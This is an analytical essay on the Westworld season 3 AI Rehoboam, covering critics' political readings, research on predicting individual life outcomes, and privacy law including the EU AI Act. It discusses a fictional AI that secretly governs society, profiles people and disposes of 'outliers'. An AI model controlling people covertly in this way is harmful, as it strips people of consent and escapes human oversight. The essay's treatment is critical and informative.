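Caleb's problem differs from that of the hosts in season 1, whose decisions somebody had written for them. He can decide what he likes, but employers won't hire him and the system won't let him have children. A person with perfectly free will could still be trapped this way. The season works best when it simply shows Caleb looking for work, and is weakest when its characters talk as if the two problems were the same.

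Watts also thought Rehoboam was "nicely imagined" but perhaps too much like the Machine in *Person of Interest*, the CBS series that Nolan created before *Westworld*. The Machine watches people through cameras and phones and predicts violent crimes. It gives its inventor the identity number of someone involved, and he and his colleagues have to work out whether that person is the victim or the culprit, then intervene. Rehoboam watches people in much the same way but leaves far less to human judgement. It is closer to Samaritan, a rival AI in the later seasons of *Person of Interest*, which tries to manage society and get rid of people who disrupt it. Nolan had therefore already told a version of this story, although the earlier one spent little time on its victims' search for work.

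### Whom the system serves

Nussbaum asks why a world run by one AI to protect humanity still has wars, rampant inequality and people without healthcare. She suggests that an unequal society might be easier to control, and that armies have always given rulers a use for violent young men with no money. She thinks the show ignored both explanations. She is too harsh about war, because Serac does use it to dispose of outliers.

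*Westworld y el canon conservador* (Barría-Rodríguez, 2021) quotes Solomon, the earlier machine, saying in episode 7 that crime, hunger and want fell worldwide once the programme against outliers began. Caleb's Los Angeles could therefore be very unequal and still be an improvement on what came before. But viewers have only Solomon's word for this, and Solomon helped to design the programme.

Faucheux is harsher, describing the system as "eugenic population control" intended to get the most labour out of people. The eugenics claim is well founded. Caleb's file forbids him to have children, and Solomon lists preventing offspring among the benefits of removing outliers. The Spool also called Serac's plan "eugenics-fueled". The labour claim is weaker, since Serac says he wants to prevent extinction, and a robot already does most of Caleb's job in the premiere. Faucheux also says Rehoboam makes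 its forecasts from Delos's data, but Serac is still trying to obtain that data.

Her comparison between the park and the city is more convincing. She argues that the myth of the Wild West gave people in the park an illusion of freedom, and that the idea of meritocracy does the same for people outside it. Caleb's remarks on meritocracy in the premiere directly support this.

### A machine against revolution

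Camilo Barría-Rodríguez, a historian writing in the Chilean journal *Atenea*, gives the fullest political reading of Rehoboam. He analysed all eight episodes of the season but draws his evidence from the second and the last four, so his reading is of the season rather than of "Parce Domine". He argues that Rehoboam is the ultimate machine of counter-revolution, and that Serac belongs to a conservative tradition that fears disorder more than it values liberty.

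He first interprets the ring on the screen as an eclipse, in which the sun and moon line up when Rehoboam's plan is holding and darkness spreads when it isn't. Episode 5 supports this when Serac recalls that for a time "the sun and the moon aligned". The ring also appears on his wristwatch in that episode, so Nerdist's early guess that Serac was reading the alerts looks correct for at least some of them.

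Barría-Rodríguez next turns to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who argued that people owe obedience to a ruler who protects them. Hobbes thought that if everyone followed their own opinion of good and evil, disagreement would lead to hatred and finally to civil war. Serac reasons similarly about outliers. But Hobbes's subjects agree to have a ruler and know who it is, whereas almost nobody in the series knows that Rehoboam governs them. Barría-Rodríguez acknowledges that Rehoboam operates in secret, but doesn't treat this as a serious difficulty for the comparison.

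Barría-Rodríguez takes from Edmund Burke, the British critic of the French Revolution, the idea that people who can't restrain their own appetites need restraint from outside, which describes Rehoboam's role well enough. But Burke's followers also distrust anyone who tries to design a society from above, as Rehoboam does, because no single planner can know what millions of people know between them. Barría-Rodríguez sees this tension and answers that Serac isn't a utopian, since he only wants to prevent collapse and doesn't promise a world without classes or suffering. That answer is hard to reconcile with Serac's boast that human history used to be improvised and is now planned years ahead.

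Joseph de Maistre, a monarchist who also opposed the French Revolution, fits better. He wanted a counter-revolution to be the opposite of a revolution, a return to stability rather than an upheaval in the other direction. Barría-Rodríguez adds that conservative thinkers often begin with a shock. Burke had seen the Gordon riots in London in 1780, and Serac saw Paris destroyed. The on-screen evidence for this comparison is strong, because Serac explains his whole career by that memory.

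The paper also compares Serac with the American founders, who distrusted the masses and wanted rival interests to hold one another in check. The historian Richard Hofstadter called this a "harmonious system of mutual frustration". Barría-Rodríguez finds a criminal version of it in Rico, which used outliers to catch other outliers. He quotes Solomon saying that "we" created an app to regulate crime, which shows that Rico was part of the system, though in the premiere it had looked like a way around it.

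Some of his claims go beyond what the season shows. He writes that Rehoboam contains its enemies rather than exterminating them, which overlooks Serac's use of war. He also thinks the finale confirms that humanity will collapse without a guardian, although the story ends before anyone could know. The evidence supports little more than The Ringer's suggestion, made after episode 5, that Rehoboam was a cage that both trapped people and kept them safe.

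Barría-Rodríguez's most useful observation is that half of humanity received no bad news when the profiles were released. He cites the last two episodes for this figure but quotes no line from them. The people in that half had not failed, and the system had not condemned them to childlessness, so he asks what right the losers have to destroy an order that works for others. Nussbaum had complained that nobody in the show mentions the people who received no bad news, and that the writers thereby avoid asking whether Rehoboam is any less fair than a society in which success depends on parents' money or skin colour.

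If the figure is right, the question is hard for Dolores, who consulted neither half. But good news might be less welcome than he assumes, because a successful person who opened such a profile would learn that a machine had helped them succeed, partly by holding back competitors like Caleb.

### Surveillance capitalism and the larger loop

*Subverting or Reasserting?* (Sebastián-Martín, 2021) is mainly about gender, but part of it discusses season 3. Miguel Sebastián-Martín, a literary scholar at the University of Salamanca, argues that the parks were an allegory of social hierarchy, while the human world that Rehoboam scripts in season 3 depicts our own more literally, as a society driven by surveillance capitalism. The term comes from Shoshana Zuboff, who used it for business built on collecting behavioural data to predict and influence people.

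Delos fits the term very well, since it sold holidays and secretly recorded its customers. Incite fits less neatly because, although the elder Dempsey wanted to make money from predictions, Serac uses them to keep order, which is closer to what a secret police force does. Sebastián-Martín adds a caveat in a note, quoting Rob Lucas, a critic of Zuboff who thinks her account obscures a longer history of computers in state surveillance and of links between governments and companies. Rehoboam belongs in that history, since it is a privately owned machine used to threaten presidents.

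In his reading, Rehoboam keeps the "social peace" by preserving existing hierarchies and limiting how far anyone can rise. Caleb's case supports the claim about limits. The claim about hierarchies is harder to establish because the season shows little about who was rich before Rehoboam and who became rich through it. The best evidence for it is Liam, an heir and a figurehead.

Sebastián-Martín criticizes the series for attacking hierarchy while making it look inescapable. Each new setting has the same structure as the last. The writers of Delos's samurai park reused plots from Westworld, and the Forge reduced each guest to a slim book of code. Ford planned even the hosts' revolt at the end of season 1. In season 3, Dolores seems powerful mainly when she behaves like the violent men who used to control her. He concludes that domination in the series changes form but stays essentially the same,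 and that viewers may be stuck in a loop of raised and disappointed hopes.

The end of season 3 gives some reason to disagree, because Caleb destroys Rehoboam and nobody has yet replaced it. Sebastián-Martín allowed that later seasons might break the pattern. Watts expected the next season to be "Westworld on a global scale", which was more accurate, because in season 4, broadcast in 2022, hosts control humans and make them live out written storylines in a city.

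## How Rehoboam compares with real prediction and real law

Two writers who covered season 3 as it aired disagreed about how far the real world is from Rehoboam. Shoshana Wodinsky, Gizmodo's reporter on data and privacy, told her colleague Beth Elderkin that many of the parts already exist. Phones, televisions and even digital billboards send "thousands of third parties" details such as abandoned shopping carts, keywords in emails and the shops a person walks past. Wodinsky said more than 7,000 companies are in the business. She said some marketers give people "desirability scores" or "vitality scores", which can be based on education, income, criminal record and shopping history. She didn't think anyone could map out a whole life yet, but she believed the tech giants would like to.

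In *Westworld Season 3 is just a lazier version of Isaac Asimov's Foundation*, Ryan Britt granted that companies use data to influence people but found the rest of Rehoboam ludicrous. He compared it with psychohistory, the fictional mathematics of society in Asimov's novels. Hari Seldon, who invented psychohistory, forecasts the fall of a galactic empire but can't predict what any one citizen will do. Britt writes that psychohistory needs a population of around 75 billion, covers periods of about three generations, and works only on people who don't know it exists. Serac's machines, by contrast, forecast every individual on one planet after less than 30 years of work, and Rehoboam sits in a huge public building.

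The objection about the building is the weakest of these. Asimov's people have to be ignorant of the forecasts because anyone who knows a forecast can act on it, as Caleb does. But the public in *Westworld* can see the sphere without seeing what it predicts about them, which is why Nolan liked the idea of displaying it. Britt's better example is the captive from episode 7, who knows how the system works and explains it to two of the men it uses.

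### Crowds and individuals

Britt's point about numbers has a solid basis in statistics. Suppose each of a million people has a 15% chance of having a child in the next three years, and that their chances are independent. The expected number of parents is 150,000, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that, is

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.15 \times 0.85} \approx 357$$

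A forecaster who predicted 150,000, give or take 700, would be right about 95% of the time, but could still say only that any one woman had a 15% chance. Real people aren't independent, since a recession can change millions of plans at once, so even Seldon's job would be harder than this example. Rehoboam has to replace that 15% with something close to 0% or 100% for everybody.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that tested how well researchers could predict people's lives. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children's families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. For half of the families, they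 also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

The organisers scored the 160 teams with a measure called R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here y is what happened to a family, ŷ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average in the data the teams trained on. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

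The teams' predictions were also much closer to each other than to the truth. For eviction and job loss, the errors were largest for the families that experienced these events. This casts doubt on Rehoboam's most important forecast about Caleb, which is also of a rare event. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists are missing some important variables.

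The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For the median outcome, R² was only 0.01 higher than with a single-variable model. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as a teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53), but for 31% of outcomes the chosen models did no better than predicting the average. The researchers left out language models and other newer methods, and they had data on only a few thousand families, whereas Rehoboam has data on everyone.

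### From life2vec to language models

The best-known attempt to use a whole country's data is life2vec. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, built it from Danish health and employment records for 2008 to 2015. They turned each record into a short artificial "sentence", so each life became a long text, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, on these texts. They used it to predict who would survive the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, 11% above the best older methods.

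Savcisens and colleagues concluded that accurate predictions about individuals were possible after all. Outside experts were more cautious. Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher at Duke, told Scientific American that she "would not quit my job and go to the Bahamas based on this". The model's errors suggest a reason for caution. The researchers looked at five people who died although the model had placed them in or near its safest group, and found that two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack.

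A later contest in the Netherlands compared this approach with simpler ones. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report in *Births are difficult to predict* that 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with about 1,400 usable respondents, and others used government registers on the whole population, going back to the mid-1990s. An older method, an ensemble of decision trees, narrowly beat both a version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model.

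Predictions from the registers were also no better than those from the small survey, even after the researchers adjusted for the survey's higher share of births. The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have a child, which the registers didn't record. Training the register models on more than about 100,000 people improved them very little.

This weakens Britt's reasoning, though not his conclusion. He thought *Westworld* might have been more plausible if it had been set much further in the future, when Serac would have had time to collect more data. The Dutch results suggest that a few more decades of the same records wouldn't have helped Serac much. He would have needed different information, including some that he could only get by asking people.

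Luck also limits prediction. Sivak and colleagues simulated a forecaster who knew couples' ages, relationships and plans perfectly, so that only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure were left to chance. On F1, a score that combines how many of the births a model finds with how often its positive predictions are right, the best possible result with the registers was between 0.88 and 0.96. The winning register model got 0.59. Teams submitted their entries in 2024, so today's models might come closer to that limit, but better software can't remove the role of chance. Serac's "bubble of agency" in *Westworld* is a similar limit, although the show attributes it to human choice and the Dutch researchers attribute theirs to biology.

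Language models have since done better at a different task, predicting the next major event in a person's life. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained one on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. Given part of a life history, it predicted the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best older method. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly in 35.3% of cases, compared with a previous best of 15.0%.

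That is real progress, especially on timing, but the model's predictions are still less precise than Caleb's profile. When Liu and colleagues had the model predict when a particular kind of event would happen, it was off by 4.23 years on average. Rehoboam predicts Caleb's suicide a decade in advance, to within a two-year window.

Other researchers skip the life history and try to copy the person by giving a language model their answers or writing. They call the result a "digital twin". *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which such twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, or about 87.7% of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions twice. Many people give similar answers, though, so a model can score well by guessing what most people would say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that in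 many tests the models stayed near the population average, with GPT-4 a partial exception. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists stereotyping and too little individuality among the twins' faults, which is much the same complaint Caleb had about the imitation Francis.

### Why a good score isn't a known future

The Dutch register results show how a model can be useful across a group and still be unreliable for one person. About 15% of the people in the registers had a child. Among those the winning model picked out, 55% did, more than three times the usual rate, so the list would be valuable to a company selling prams. But the prediction was wrong for almost half the people on the list, and the model missed 36% of the people who did become parents.

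Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, explain this by splitting the average error of a prediction into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

X is everything on a person's record, Y is what happens to them, and f̂(X) is the prediction. The last term is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for people with identical records. Better methods and more cases can shrink it. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among those people. Shrinking it requires changing the task, for example by recording something new or predicting less far ahead.

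Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families from the Fragile Families study to find out where these differences come from. A girl they call Bella seemed from the survey data to have had a happy childhood, but after the last survey the contest used, her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella's grades collapsed. Charles, who went to school online, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because that term he was working in the basement and playing video games. His grades recovered after his mother stopped this.

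Rehoboam could remove some irreducible error because it records far more than any survey. A machine with a transcript of the day Caleb's mother left him would surely have known about Charles's basement once he had moved there, but it couldn't have known years earlier. And the more a record contains, the fewer people share it, and the harder it is to learn what usually happens to them. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts, there are far more possible records than people who have ever lived. Caleb's forecast fails for the same reason as Bella's, because Dolores wasn't in his life when Rehoboam made it.

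So Britt is right that Rehoboam's individual forecasts are implausible. But Wodinsky's concern still holds, because companies can profit from a score only slightly better than chance. An advertiser loses very little by showing prams to the wrong person. An employer who trusts a bad score may not lose much either, but the applicant loses the job. A score can also come true because people act on it.

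### Rights the show leaves out

Sarah Zarmsky argues that Rehoboam would violate international human rights law in *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium*, a 2021 essay for the blog Opinio Juris. She relies mainly on the right to privacy, which both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect against arbitrary interference. Incite collects data without meaningful consent, and she doubts that a court would accept "saving humanity" as a legitimate aim, because it is so vague.

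She infers from people's violent reaction to their profiles that they didn't know anyone was using their data. That goes a little too far, since Caleb knows that companies record him. But nobody asked him whether a company could use those records to forbid him children, and consent has to be specific to be valid. Even if a court accepted Serac's aim, he would still have to show that secretly controlling everyone was a proportionate way to achieve it.

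Zarmsky also argues that Rehoboam violates freedom of expression, because people who can't be anonymous may be afraid to speak. She says it violates the right to the "free development" of one's personality too, because algorithms judge people by the characteristics of a group and leave out their individual choices. This second argument fits Caleb especially well and is close to a plain-language version of Lundberg's formula, in which the best prediction for Caleb is the average for people whose records look like his.

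Zarmsky notes that nobody in the series mentions any of these rights, so the laws may no longer exist there. HBO's marketing, however, describes a Privacy Act that legislators wrote with Incite. In that case, a law would exist but wouldn't restrain the company it is supposed to regulate. Zarmsky also says human rights law isn't enough on its own, because it depends on states and companies being willing to respect it. For instance, the United Nations principles she cites on companies' duties aren't a binding treaty.

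Savcisens and colleagues note that Statistics Denmark, which holds the life2vec data, forbids anyone to use such a model for profiling or automated decisions about individuals. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI outright. Its first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and two of them concern practices like Rehoboam's.

The EU's AI Act bans some social scoring, by companies as well as governments. The ban covers systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Refusing Caleb a job because of his visits to a pier and his mother's illness would almost certainly meet these conditions. A recruiter's program that scored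 him only on relevant work experience probably wouldn't, though other parts of the Act regulate hiring software.

Wodinsky made the usual real-world comparison, which is with China. She said China had been testing a system that ranks citizens on their behaviour, and that people with bad scores could lose jobs, be barred from trains and have their internet slowed, though she gave no example of the slower internet. China has a collection of government blacklists and local experiments, some of which award points, rather than a single national score for every citizen. The travel bans are real, but the best-known ones come from a court blacklist of people who haven't complied with judgments, such as orders to pay a debt. People on that public list are punished for something they have already failed to do, whereas Caleb loses work over something he hasn't done, because of a file he doesn't know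 about.

The AI Act's other relevant ban is on predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already relies on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Serac's treatment of outliers only partly fits this ban, because he locks up some people for being unpredictable rather than for any particular offence. Ordinary laws against kidnapping and unlawful detention would cover those cases better. He might also try to use the Act's exemption for systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, but Rehoboam wouldn't qualify because it also decides who may marry and who gets a construction job.
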